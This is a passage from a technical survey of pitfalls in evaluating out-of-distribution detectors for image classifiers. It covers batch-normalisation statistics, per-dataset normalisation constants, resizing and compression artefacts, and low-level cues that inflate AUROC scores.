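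Large systems also have practical reasons to process inputs together. Nado and colleagues point out that graphics processors handle hundreds or thousands of inputs at once much more efficiently than one by one. They add that a company may run copies of a model in many places, each with its own kind of input. The system then has a short time, often milliseconds, to examine a whole batch before it must return predictions.

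In such cases a group test is sensible, provided that the system can form the groups without knowing which inputs are OOD. A hospital, for example, knows which scanner produced an image before anyone has decided whether that scanner's images are OOD. But a test script that sorts images by dataset name is using the label that the detector is supposed to predict.

A group result also needs to be compared with results from older detectors on groups of the same size. Suppose a new method reaches an AUROC of 0.88 on groups of 16, while an older detector reaches 0.64 on single images. If the older detector's scores behave like the feature in the example above, averaging them over the same 16 images would give 0.92. The extra images would then explain the whole improvement, and the new method would perform worse than a plain average.

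A group of video frames helps less than the same number of unrelated images, because neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture. If any two of n inputs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With a difference in means of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the AUROC for 64 inputs is 0.69, compared with 0.998 for independent inputs. Adding more frames hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below 0.5. A test on 64 unrelated photographs would therefore badly overstate how well the detector could do with 64 consecutive frames.

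Group tests have two further drawbacks. The system has to wait until the group is complete, which takes over an hour if a camera takes one picture a minute and the group size is 64. The test also gives a single result for the whole group, so if the system rejects a group that is half ID, it discards the ID inputs too.

### Tests designed for groups

Some methods are designed to judge groups. Nado and colleagues mention one, a typicality test for generative models that Eric Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019. It averages the log-likelihoods of the images in a group and flags the group if that average is too far above or below the average for ID data. The two-sided likelihood score does much the same for single images.

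Suppose the log-likelihoods of ID images have a standard deviation of 20, and a certain kind of OOD image has an average log-likelihood 20 higher than theirs. A single OOD image is typically one standard deviation above the ID average, which would not be unusual for an ID image. But the average over 16 ID images has a standard deviation of only 5, so the average over 16 of these OOD images is typically four standard deviations above the ID average.

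The typicality test needs no examples of OOD data, but it needs groups whose members share a source. Averaging over a group also helps only if the two datasets' average likelihoods differ, and a small difference requires large groups. On FashionMNIST against KMNIST, RealNVP's likelihoods had an AUROC of 0.47 for single images, which is close to chance. If those likelihoods were normal with equal spread, it would take groups of several hundred images to reach a separation equivalent to an AUROC of 0.92.

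*Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to the activations of an ordinary classifier. For each channel, the method averages the activations over all images in the batch and all positions in each image, then subtracts the channel's average on the training data, which is available from the batch normalisation layers. The simplest version of the score is the average size of these differences over all channels.

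The batch mean is exactly what training mode removes. Their score can therefore detect the shared shift that the single-channel detector lost.

On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD dataset, the score reached an AUROC of 0.999 with batches of only four images. Earlier statistical tests of this kind often needed fifty or more. The difference is partly because the score combines many channels and, within each channel, averages over many positions in each image.

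The AUROC in this experiment explicitly compares batches with batches, so it measures how well the score detects groups. Running the normal formula backwards gives a rough equivalent for single images. If the score behaved like an average of four independent normal scores, an AUROC of 0.999 for a group would correspond to about 0.94 for one image. This is only a guide to the scale, because the real score takes absolute values after averaging.

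For single images, Dong and colleagues add a small classifier that learns which channels matter. This removes the need for a group, but the classifier needs examples of what to reject. In one experiment, they trained it to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, and then tested it on four OOD datasets it hadn't seen. With ResNet-34, the AUROCs were between 0.985 and 0.992. When no OOD dataset was available, they made artificial examples by shuffling the pixels of ID images, which a deployed system could also do. The test results would be much less informative if the classifier were trained on the same OOD dataset used for testing, as van Amersfoort and colleagues warned.

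### Finding the odd ones in a batch

A detector can also use the batch as a reference and look for the inputs that differ from the rest. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*. They imagine a detector that receives medical images from a new type of scanner. Every image differs from the training data, but the users want to find only the few that show something abnormal.

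What counts as an anomaly therefore depends on the batch. A picture of a cat is normal in a batch of cat pictures but anomalous in a batch of dog pictures. The simplest version of the method standardises each input with the batch statistics and uses its squared distance from zero as the score. If most of the batch is normal, the normal inputs lie near zero and the anomalies lie far from it.

The formula for mixed batches shows why most of the inputs have to be normal. If 20% of a batch are extreme anomalies, the anomalies lie two standard deviations from the batch mean and the normal inputs lie half a standard deviation from it. At 50%, both are one standard deviation away, and the score can't separate them. Above 50%, the normal inputs are farther from the mean, so they look like the anomalies.

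The full method, ACR (adaptive centred representations), trains a network to use this effect. Each training batch consists mostly of images from one class, with some from other classes that the network learns to treat as anomalies. Over many batches, every class appears in both roles, so the network can't memorise which classes are normal and has to compare each image with the rest of the batch. The method worked only when the network used batch normalisation both in training and at test time. With any other combination, the AUROC was about 0.5.

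Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 images with added noise. They treated one class at a time as normal and all other classes as anomalies, and they varied the share of anomalies. They compared it with an ordinary ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. The ResNet's score was the distance of an image's features from zero, computed once with stored statistics and once with the test batch's statistics.

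| Share of anomalies | ResNet-152, stored statistics | ResNet-152, batch statistics | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.756 | 0.625 | 0.877 |
| 5% | 0.732 | 0.618 | 0.863 |
| 10% | 0.732 | 0.612 | 0.859 |
| 20% | 0.699 | 0.602 | 0.856 |

In the two ResNet columns, switching an ordinary network to batch statistics lowered the AUROC by roughly 0.10 to 0.13. Song and colleagues and Sun and colleagues found large gains with batches that the experimenters had put together by source, whereas here normal and anomalous images shared a batch. One might have expected batch statistics to help by correcting for the noise, since it affected every image.

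This result comes from one network with one simple score, and it didn't carry over to a set of medical images of organs. On those images, the ResNet-152 was close to chance with either kind of statistics, with an AUROC of 0.542 for both when 1% of the images were anomalies. It is too early to conclude that mixed batches always lower the AUROC, but the comparison does show that batch statistics don't automatically help once an image's source can't be inferred from its batch.

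ACR itself lost only about 0.02 as the share of anomalies rose from 1% to 20%, but it needed enough other images for comparison. With one anomaly per batch, the AUROC was 0.664 for batches of 3, 0.779 for batches of 6 and 0.848 for batches of 16. Batch size and the share of anomalies both change in this series, because one anomaly is a third of the smallest batch and a sixteenth of the largest. In separate tests with a fixed share of anomalies, the results levelled off at around 40 images.

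ACR doesn't need to know which inputs are anomalous or which belong together, but its users need good reason to believe that most of each batch is normal. Li and colleagues defend this assumption in two ways. They cite a collection of 57 anomaly detection datasets in which the average share of anomalies is 5%. They also show that if a batch of B inputs is a random sample from data with a share p of anomalies, where p is below one half, the chance that anomalies make up half the batch or more is at most

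exp(−2B(0.5 − p)²).

With 20% anomalies and batches of 60, that is about 1 in 49,000.

The calculation is right for random samples, but a broken camera's bad images arrive together and may fill whole batches, even if they make up only 1% of the year's images. ACR would then treat the bad images as normal. It therefore fails on the runs of OOD inputs that justify a group test. It suits rare anomalies scattered among normal inputs, while the typicality test and neural mean discrepancy suit changes that affect a whole group.

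Li and colleagues also describe a way to avoid relying on the test batch, which is to compute the means and variances from a separate collection of data, fix them, and then score new inputs one at a time. The hospital in their example could use a few hundred ordinary scans from the new machine, so the reference values would suit the new source.

### Correcting a shift instead of reporting it

Nado and colleagues used test-batch statistics on corrupted images, a method they call prediction-time batch normalisation. They measured accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They didn't test OOD detection, so their results don't show whether batch statistics make a detector better or worse.

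They assume that all the inputs in a batch are independent samples from one unknown distribution. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, batches of 100 gave most of the benefit. They also tried storing the statistics of the first batch from each corrupted test set and using them for all later batches from that set, and the results were only slightly worse. This means that after the first batch, a prediction doesn't have to depend on the other images in its batch. But the experimenters knew where each corrupted set began, and a deployed system would have to find out from its metadata or detect the change itself.

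Another experiment combined up to 19 types of corruption in the same test. The benefit shrank, but calibration was still better than with the stored training statistics. This somewhat relaxes the assumption of a single common source. It doesn't show what happens when a few unfamiliar objects appear among familiar ones, because every image still belonged to a known class.

Batch statistics can also do harm when there is little to correct. On ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected to match the original ImageNet test data, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 62.0% with stored statistics to 58.3% with batch statistics. Its calibration error also fell, from 0.085 to 0.065, which means its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Nado and colleagues found that batch statistics worsened results on corrupted images for a model pretrained on 300 million other images.

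Their method complicates the rule that an OOD test should always use evaluation mode. If a company runs its classifier with batch statistics because this improves accuracy, a detector that reads the classifier's activations will also depend on those statistics. A test in evaluation mode would then measure a different system from the one in use. The better test also uses batch statistics, with the same mix of inputs in each batch as in practice, including a realistic share of OOD inputs.

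### A group inside one image

The strongest results in the *DisCoPatch* series came from homogeneous batches of whole images, a setting that its authors themselves consider unsuitable for many applications. Their actual detector avoids the problem by making a group out of a single image. It works like this:

1. Resize the image to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out a number of random patches, each 64 by 64 pixels.
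2. Pass the patches through the network and normalise them with their own common mean and variance.
3. Average the scores of the patches to get one score for the image.

A modified batch normalisation layer keeps separate statistics for each image's patches, so several images can go through the network at the same time without affecting each other's scores. The detector relies on each set of patches coming from a single image, but a deployed system always has a record of which patches it cut from which image.

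The results are less spectacular than those for homogeneous batches of whole images, at least for near-OOD data:

| What shares the statistics | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 whole images from one dataset | 0.993 | 2% | 0.961 |
| 64 patches from one image | 0.951 | 29% | 0.966 |

The two rows come from separately trained networks of different design, so grouping does not account for all of the difference. Even so, the FPR95 column shows how misleading it would be to quote the first row for a detector that has to judge single images. The second row is directly comparable with other single-image detectors and compares well with them, since the best near-OOD AUROC among the other methods in the *DisCoPatch* comparison was 0.897.

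Adding patches improves detection by less and less. The near-OOD AUROC was 0.903 with 4 patches, 0.943 with 16, 0.951 with 64 and 0.953 with 512. Random patches from one image overlap and share lighting, colours and objects, so they are far from independent. The formula for correlated inputs predicts this kind of levelling off.

*DisCoPatch* tests how much the shared statistics contribute by replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation, which uses only each patch's own statistics, and retraining the network. With 64 patches, the near-OOD AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.928. For ImageNet images with corruptions such as blur and noise, the AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.862. The shared statistics therefore matter most when a change affects the whole image. A photograph with one small strange object is harder to detect, because most of its patches are ordinary and averaging over all of them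 can hide the few that aren't.

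## Normalising both datasets with the same constants

An evaluation should normalise every test image, ID or OOD, with the constants used to train the network. A deployed system would have to know that a digit came from MNIST before it could choose MNIST's constants, and that knowledge would make the detector unnecessary.

Mixing the datasets within each batch helps with the batch-statistics problem, but it does not remove the differences caused by normalising them with different constants. The data loader normalises each image separately, before batching, so these differences remain whatever the batch contains.

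Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification*, follow van Amersfoort and colleagues in normalising both test sets with the training set's mean and standard deviation. Their detector measures how centrally an image's features lie among the training features of a class. It reached an AUROC of 0.971 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, compared with 0.955 for DUQ. They used DUQ's network with a narrower penultimate layer, which makes the comparison fairer than most. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) also reports using one normalisation scheme for both datasets.

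Like the DUQ paper, neither gives an AUROC for separate constants. Arithmetic can at least show what such constants do to the pixels.

The right constants are the ones used to train the network, which may differ from those of the ID dataset. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses pretrained networks and normalises CIFAR-10, SVHN and the other image sets with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation. This follows the rule, although ImageNet is neither the ID nor the OOD dataset in those tests.

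### Clothing and digits on two scales

With the constants from the DUQ code (0.2861 and 0.3530 for FashionMNIST, 0.1307 and 0.3081 for MNIST), the digits take these values:

| MNIST images | FashionMNIST's constants | MNIST's own constants |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixel | −0.81 | −0.42 |
| White pixel | 2.02 | 2.82 |
| Mean over all pixels | −0.44 | 0 |
| Standard deviation over all pixels | 0.87 | 1 |

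In the first column, black and white have the same values as in the clothing images from training. In the second column, the background of every digit is −0.42. Some pixels within the clothes have about that value, but their black background never does. White becomes 2.82, which no pixel could reach under the training constants.

Normalising MNIST with its own constants has the same effect as editing the digits and then normalising them correctly. The edit changes the black background from 0 to 0.14, a dark grey, and the white strokes from 1 to 1.28. Since 1 is the brightest possible pixel, no camera or scanner could have produced the digits the network receives.

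Normalising two datasets with different constants can let even a crude detector separate them. If we split the FashionMNIST test set at random and call one half OOD, no detector should achieve an AUROC above 0.5 except by luck, because both halves come from the same distribution. But suppose we normalise the "OOD" half with MNIST's constants and the other half with FashionMNIST's, then use the smallest pixel value in each image as the OOD score. Nearly every clothing image contains a black pixel, so the score is −0.42 for almost all images in the "OOD" half and −0.81 for almost all in the other, which gives an AUROC close to 1.

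A real network doesn't look up the smallest pixel, but its first layer does pass the change on. If x′ is a pixel value under the shared constants, its value under MNIST's constants is

x″ = 1.15x′ + 0.50.

A filter in the first layer multiplies neighbouring pixels by weights and adds the results. The change makes this weighted sum 1.15 times as large and adds 0.50 times the sum of the weights. The weights of a filter that responds to edges often sum to roughly zero, so the change only strengthens the contrast slightly. For any other filter, it also adds the same amount at every position in every digit, except at the image borders. Because this shift is common to all the digits, it can change Δ, the difference between the mean scores.

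Whether it raises the AUROC depends on the score. A score based on distance to the clothing classes will probably grow if the input moves away from anything in the training data, which fits the warning from van Amersfoort and colleagues. But a classifier could become more confident on the altered digits, which would lower the AUROC.

### Differences that separate constants hide

The lower half of the table shows the opposite effect. Digits are darker on average than clothing and vary less from pixel to pixel. Normalising MNIST with its own constants removes both differences, since it sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

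With colour photographs, the choice of normalisation constants can be the main influence on the result. Commonly used constants for the red channel are a mean of 0.4914 and a standard deviation of 0.2470 for CIFAR-10, and 0.4377 and 0.1980 for SVHN. Under CIFAR-10's constants, SVHN's red channel has a mean of about −0.22 and a standard deviation of about 0.80, because the house numbers are a little darker than the training photographs and have less contrast. Under SVHN's own constants, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, the same as CIFAR-10's, so a detector can no longer use these differences to tell the datasets apart.

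In the extreme case, normalising the OOD data with their own constants removes the shift entirely. Suppose a faulty camera halves the brightness of every pixel. Under the original constants, a white shirt drops from 2.02 to 0.61, which a detector might well detect. But the fault also halves the mean and standard deviation, so if an experimenter computes new constants from the dim images, every pixel returns to its original normalised value. The AUROC is then 0.5 for any detector. The same happens whenever the OOD images are copies of ID images with a different brightness and contrast.

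This is the pixel-level version of an effect that Sun observed inside a network, where OOD images looked ordinary once a layer standardised them with their own statistics. Separate constants can create a difference between the datasets or remove a real one, and can do both in the same dataset pair, so they don't reliably inflate a detector's measured performance.

### Do shared constants make the test too easy?

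A possible objection to this rule is that ID constants centre the ID images but not the OOD images, so a detector might separate the datasets by brightness alone. On this view, each dataset should have its own constants to make the comparison fair.

SVHN's normalised values are off-centre because its images are darker than CIFAR-10's in the red channel, and they would be darker in deployment too. Shared constants apply the same reversible formula to every pixel, so two images are identical after normalisation exactly when they were identical before it. They also keep every valid pixel within the range of values possible in training.

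The complaint does raise the reasonable question of whether darkness should count as a reason to call an image OOD. It should if the detector is meant to catch camera failures, but if the detector has to notice new kinds of objects in any light, success on dark images is little evidence that it can. In that case the experimenter has picked an unsuitable dataset pair, and changing the constants for one of the two datasets is a poor way to fix that.

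A system can soundly make a detector ignore overall brightness and contrast by subtracting each image's own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation, in both training and use. Unlike normalising each dataset with its own constants, this doesn't require knowing where an image came from. However, the detector can then no longer detect that a camera is dim. An experimenter can also run a second test with the brightness of the two datasets matched, and report it beside the main result as a check on what the detector responds to.

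Separate constants are legitimate if they belong to a device whose identity is available to the system, such as a hospital scanner with its own calibration. The test must then apply the same calibration to normal and abnormal scans from the same machine.

### The resized LSUN and ImageNet images

Besides normalising pixel values, preprocessing has to bring images to the right size, and a mistake in that step affected widely used test data for years.

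CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels. To test their 2018 detection method, ODIN, on OOD images of the same size, Liang and colleagues shrank photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. Other researchers adopted the resized files. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) found that these files contained artificial noise and traced it to incorrect resizing.

The likely problem is aliasing. When a program shrinks a photograph from 256 pixels across to 32, each new pixel replaces a block of 64 old ones. A good method averages over the block, while the simplest, nearest-neighbour interpolation, keeps only one of the old pixels. If the fine detail in the photograph acts like independent noise with variance τ², averaging reduces its variance to τ²/64, while keeping a single pixel leaves it at τ². With nearest-neighbour interpolation, the fine detail therefore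 contributes 64 times as much to the squared difference between neighbouring pixels as it does with averaging, and the small image looks grainy.

Tack and colleagues checked for graininess with a score that uses no neural network. For each image, they summed the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The score is the distance between that sum and its average over the CIFAR-10 training images. They also made new versions of both OOD sets with a standard PyTorch resizing function. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. "Rotation prediction" is a detector trained to tell how far an image has been rotated. CSI, their own method, learns to match altered copies of a photograph but to keep rotated copies apart.

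| Detector | LSUN, old | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, old | ImageNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring-pixel score | 0.957 | 0.441 | 0.905 | 0.528 |
| Rotation prediction | 0.892 | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.832 |
| CSI without class labels | 0.975 | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.933 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.907 | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.874 |
| Supervised contrastive classifier | 0.928 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.905 |
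| CSI with class labels | 0.963 | 0.921 | 0.962 | 0.924 |

Adding up pixel differences beat an ordinary classifier on the old LSUN files but did slightly worse than chance on the corrected ones. This was because the corrected LSUN images were a little closer to the CIFAR-10 average than CIFAR-10's own test images were.

The trained detectors lost much less, so they had been using more than graininess. But they lost unequal amounts, which changed the gaps between methods and means that old results can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount. With class labels, CSI led the supervised contrastive classifier by 0.035 on the old LSUN files but by only 0.005 on the corrected ones. Without labels, its lead over rotation prediction grew from 0.083 to 0.126.

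The old and corrected sets also contain different photographs, so resizing may not account for all of the fall. Tack and colleagues drew the new LSUN set from that collection's training images and the new ImageNet set from a 30-class subset, without four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. Removing the overlap should, if anything, make detection easier, so it can't explain the fall.

### One set of photographs, shrunk four ways

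The anchoring paper has a cleaner experiment. It takes the same 10,000 LSUN test images, shrinks them with four methods from the Python library Pillow, and gives all four versions to the same detectors. These are the AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset:

| Detector | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.940 | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.924 |
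| Gram matrices | 0.992 | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.913 |
| AMP | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.972 |

The Gram-matrix detector measures how strongly pairs of channels respond together and compares the result with the range seen on training images. AMP, the paper's own method, gives the network a random reference image along with the input and checks whether the network's predictions stay the same when the reference changes.

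The Gram-matrix detector ranks first when the images are resized with nearest-neighbour interpolation and last when they are resized with bicubic interpolation, with its FPR95 rising from 1.8% to 49.0%. The photographs, the network and the score are the same in both tests, so the resizing method accounts for the whole change. AMP's developers chose the comparison, and it favours their method, but the Gram-matrix detector's worse result with bicubic images doesn't depend on how good AMP is.

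The effect was larger with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. The energy score dropped from 0.893 on nearest-neighbour images to 0.757 on bicubic ones, and even AMP dropped from 0.905 to 0.817.

The name of an interpolation method may not be enough to reproduce a result. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports that linear interpolation caused severe aliasing and made OOD images easy to detect, so its experiments use Lanczos instead. In the table above, Pillow's bilinear method gives almost the same AUROCs as Lanczos. The results probably disagree because Pillow averages over a wider area when it shrinks an image, while bilinear interpolation in some other libraries combines only the few nearest pixels. An experimenter should therefore record the library and its settings as well as the method.

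LSUN is also available as a set of small crops, which test a detector differently from the shrunken images. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the anchoring paper reports an energy-score AUROC of 0.935 on the crops and 0.792 on the shrunken images. A result "on LSUN" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set was used.

Resizing is harder to make fair than normalisation, because the same code can affect two datasets differently. A function that resizes every image to 32 by 32 leaves CIFAR-10 unchanged but discards most of the pixels in an LSUN photograph. The scaling paper has to enlarge CIFAR-10 instead, because its networks need larger images. It shrinks CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, to 32 by 32 before enlarging it like the rest. The stated reason is to match an earlier study, but it also keeps the portraits from being sharper than the enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

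### File compression

JPEG compression leaves faint block patterns and removes fine detail. If one dataset is stored as JPEG and the other in a lossless format, a detector may respond to the difference in compression. Much of the evidence comes from the related task of telling real photographs from AI-generated images. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) notes that some datasets for that task store all the real images as JPEG and all the generated ones in a lossless format.

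In *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), detectors trained on such data tended to classify generated images as natural after compression, but compression didn't change how they classified natural images. These detectors learned from both natural and generated images, so they could learn file format as a shortcut. An OOD detector normally trains only on ID data, so it can't learn the shortcut that way.

A detector can still treat compression as unfamiliar. *Toward Reliable Models for Authenticating Multimedia Content* (2020) trained a network that estimates its own uncertainty on uncompressed images, then compressed the test images at two quality settings. The uncertainty rose with the amount of compression. This is desirable if compressed files are outside the system's intended use. If compression is only an accident of how the OOD dataset was stored, the test counts detecting it as successful OOD detection.

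The obvious remedy is to save both datasets in the same format. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) does this in one experiment, saving its generated images as JPEGs because the real ones were JPEGs.

The remedy is incomplete, however, because images keep traces of earlier processing. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector's AUROC appeared to rise by 0.022 under heavy compression. Saving all images at the same high quality first reduced the rise to 0.011. Almost all of the remaining rise came from images generated by BigGAN, which were small and had been enlarged. On those images alone, compression raised the AUROC from 0.879 to 0.979.

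A control can show how much of a result comes from processing. *Déjà VAE* (2026) compares detectors before and after matching the sizes and shapes of real and generated images. Matching requires an extra round of resizing and JPEG compression, which could itself affect the detectors. The paper therefore also tests a third version of the images, with the same resizing factor and compression but the original shape and content. Most of each detector's drop in performance already appeared in this version, so it was due to the processing and not to the loss of a size or shape cue.

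The same idea works for OOD detection. An evaluator can take high-resolution photographs that belong to the ID classes, apply the OOD dataset's resizing and compression, and score them with the detector. If the detector rejects them about as often as it rejects the OOD images, its AUROC on that dataset pair largely measures differences in how the image files were processed.

### Grey images, pooled constants and tables

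Some common tests give greyscale images to a colour network. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) follows OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that includes MNIST among the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10. The data loader usually copies the grey value into the red, green and blue channels, then normalises each channel with CIFAR-10's constants. A black background becomes −1.99, −1.98 and −1.71, the same values as a black area in a CIFAR-10 photograph. If the loader instead applies MNIST's constants before copying, the background becomes −0.42 in all three channels, which is close to the values of a medium grey area in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

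Even with correct conversion, the missing colour remains a difference between the two datasets. *Improving OOD Generalization of Pre-trained Encoders via Aligned Embedding-Space Ensembles* (2024) treats coloured copies of MNIST digits as OOD for a network that has seen only black-and-white ones, and does the same with cropped copies. The digits themselves haven't changed, so the shift consists entirely of the colour or the cropping.

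A less obvious mistake is to compute one pair of constants from the ID and OOD data together. Both datasets are then normalised in the same way, so the constants don't introduce a difference between them. But computing the constants requires OOD data that a deployed system wouldn't have, and the results don't match the constants used in training. With equal numbers of FashionMNIST and MNIST images, the pooled mean is 0.208 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.340, so black becomes −0.61 and white 2.33 in both datasets. Even the ID images are then scaled differently than in training, which may lower the classifier's accuracy and shift the ID scores.

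Tabular data needs the same care, because a feature's scale may be what makes a record OOD. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) tested detectors on intensive-care records. In one experiment, they made artificial OOD records by multiplying a single feature by 10, 100 or 1,000, and repeated this with 100 choices of feature. The table gives average AUROCs on eICU, one of their two datasets, for a method that compares local densities and for the highest class probability of a ResNet classifier.

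| Factor | Local density | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.844 | 0.494 |
| 100 | 0.894 | 0.351 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.168 |

If someone standardised the altered records with their own mean and standard deviation, the factor F would cancel:

(Fx − Fm) / (Fs) = (x − m) / s.

Both detectors would then score about 0.5 at every factor, which would hide the density method's success and the fact that the classifier grows more confident as the error gets worse. This mistake is easy to make in scikit-learn, a common Python library, because `transform` applies the stored training constants, whereas `fit_transform` computes new ones from whatever table it receives.

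## Dataset pairs that are too easy

Two datasets can differ in brightness, contrast, smoothness or compressibility even after identical preprocessing. These properties are low-level cues, meaning that they separate the datasets regardless of what the images depict. If such a cue affects the OOD score, a high AUROC doesn't show that the detector recognises unfamiliar content.

The formula for normal scores shows how completely a cue can determine the result. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the difference in means, Δ, is the sum of a shift due to unfamiliar content and a shift due to a cue.

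| Shift due to content | AUROC without a cue | AUROC with a cue that adds 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

With the cue, a detector that ignores content reaches 0.96. The cue also shrinks the gap between a weak detector and a better one from 0.12 to 0.01. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) make a similar complaint about real benchmarks. They note that some had scores above 99%, and they see little value in raising a score from 99.2% to 99.4%.

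### Compressibility

Images with large flat areas compress to smaller files than busy ones. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that this property has an excessive influence on the likelihoods of generative models. In one experiment, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they started with random noise, averaged neighbouring pixels and enlarged the result to the original size, then repeated this with more averaging. The images became simpler at each step but never depicted anything, so their content can't explain any rise in likelihood.

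The RealNVP results from the section on batch statistics suggest how well simplicity alone can separate two datasets. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.07 on SVHN. Reversing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so calling the most likely images OOD would have given 0.93. The same reversal gives 0.90 on FashionMNIST against MNIST. If Serrà and colleagues are right about what likelihoods measure, both figures come largely from a rule that simple images are OOD. The rule gives about 0.5 on the two pairs where the likelihoods overlapped, CIFAR-10 against ImageNet and FashionMNIST against KMNIST.

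Serrà and colleagues use compressibility to correct the likelihood. Their score is

S(x) = −ℓ(x) − L(x),

where ℓ(x) is the model's log-likelihood and L(x) is the size of the compressed image, both in bits per dimension. An ordinary compressor also amounts to a crude model of images, one that gives simple images a high probability, so S(x) compares two models. Take RealNVP's average costs of 3.48 bits for CIFAR-10 and 2.44 for SVHN, and suppose that the compressor needs 5.5 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 3.5 for a house number. The scores are then −2.02 and −1.06, and the house number correctly gets the higher one.

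Serrà and colleagues report that the corrected score matches or outperforms earlier methods on a wide range of datasets and models. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) applied it to diffusion models, where it did much worse. Its average AUROC over twelve dataset pairs was 0.576, against 0.584 for the uncorrected likelihood. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it scored 0.540 and the uncorrected likelihood 0.545. The uncorrected likelihood was close to chance on that pair, not strongly reversed as with RealNVP, so there was less of a reversal to correct. It is unclear why the correction gave no improvement at all.

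### Early layers

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) built a detector that works almost entirely with small-scale patterns. It takes the output of one early layer of a trained classifier and averages the size of each channel's activations over all image positions. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data, turns these averages into a score.

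When the classifier was VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, they used its second convolutional layer. Each activation there depends on a window of only five by five pixels, and the averaging discards where in the image the window was. The detector therefore has no way to represent a wheel or a face, let alone a car or a person. These are its AUROCs beside those of the classifier's highest class probability:

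| ID data and network | OOD data | Highest class probability | Early layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | FashionMNIST | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| MNIST, small network | Omniglot | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | TinyImageNet | 0.876 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | LSUN | 0.902 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | SVHN | 0.891 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | TinyImageNet | 0.877 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | SVHN | 0.930 | 0.987 |

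The early layer performs best in every row. With VGG-16, a summary of five-pixel windows separates house numbers from animals and vehicles better than the probabilities of a classifier that recognises the animals and vehicles do.

The most suspicious result is for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The detector makes no mistakes, even though a person who couldn't read the alphabets would have to look at whole characters to tell some of them from digits. The original Omniglot files show dark strokes on a white background, the reverse of MNIST, so unless someone inverted them, a detector could separate the two datasets by brightness alone. The shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet photographs may also contain resizing artefacts like those in the previous section.

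Abdelzad and colleagues see their result as a strength of early layers. They think early layers describe the dataset as a whole, while late layers keep what distinguishes one class from another. That is a good reason to use early layers to detect images from a faulty camera or an unexpected type of scan, but a weaker reason to expect them to detect a new kind of animal photographed by the same camera. Abdelzad and colleagues didn't test a dataset pair like CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

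Their choice of layer may also bias the results. They picked the layer with the lowest detection error on an OOD dataset, FashionMNIST for the MNIST network and TinyImageNet for the others, and both datasets also appear in the results. The bias is probably small for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, since TinyImageNet, LSUN, iSUN (another set of scenes) and SVHN all led to the same layer. But all four differ from CIFAR-10 in source and processing, so this doesn't show which layer would be best for an OOD dataset in the same style as CIFAR-10.

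### Reversed likelihoods and swapped pairs

The early-layer detector easily separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, but likelihood failed badly on this pair because models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to SVHN images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) made this reversal widely known and found it in three kinds of generative model. FashionMNIST against MNIST became notorious for the same reason. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the reversal for rectified flows, a recent type of model that turns noise into images along nearly straight paths.

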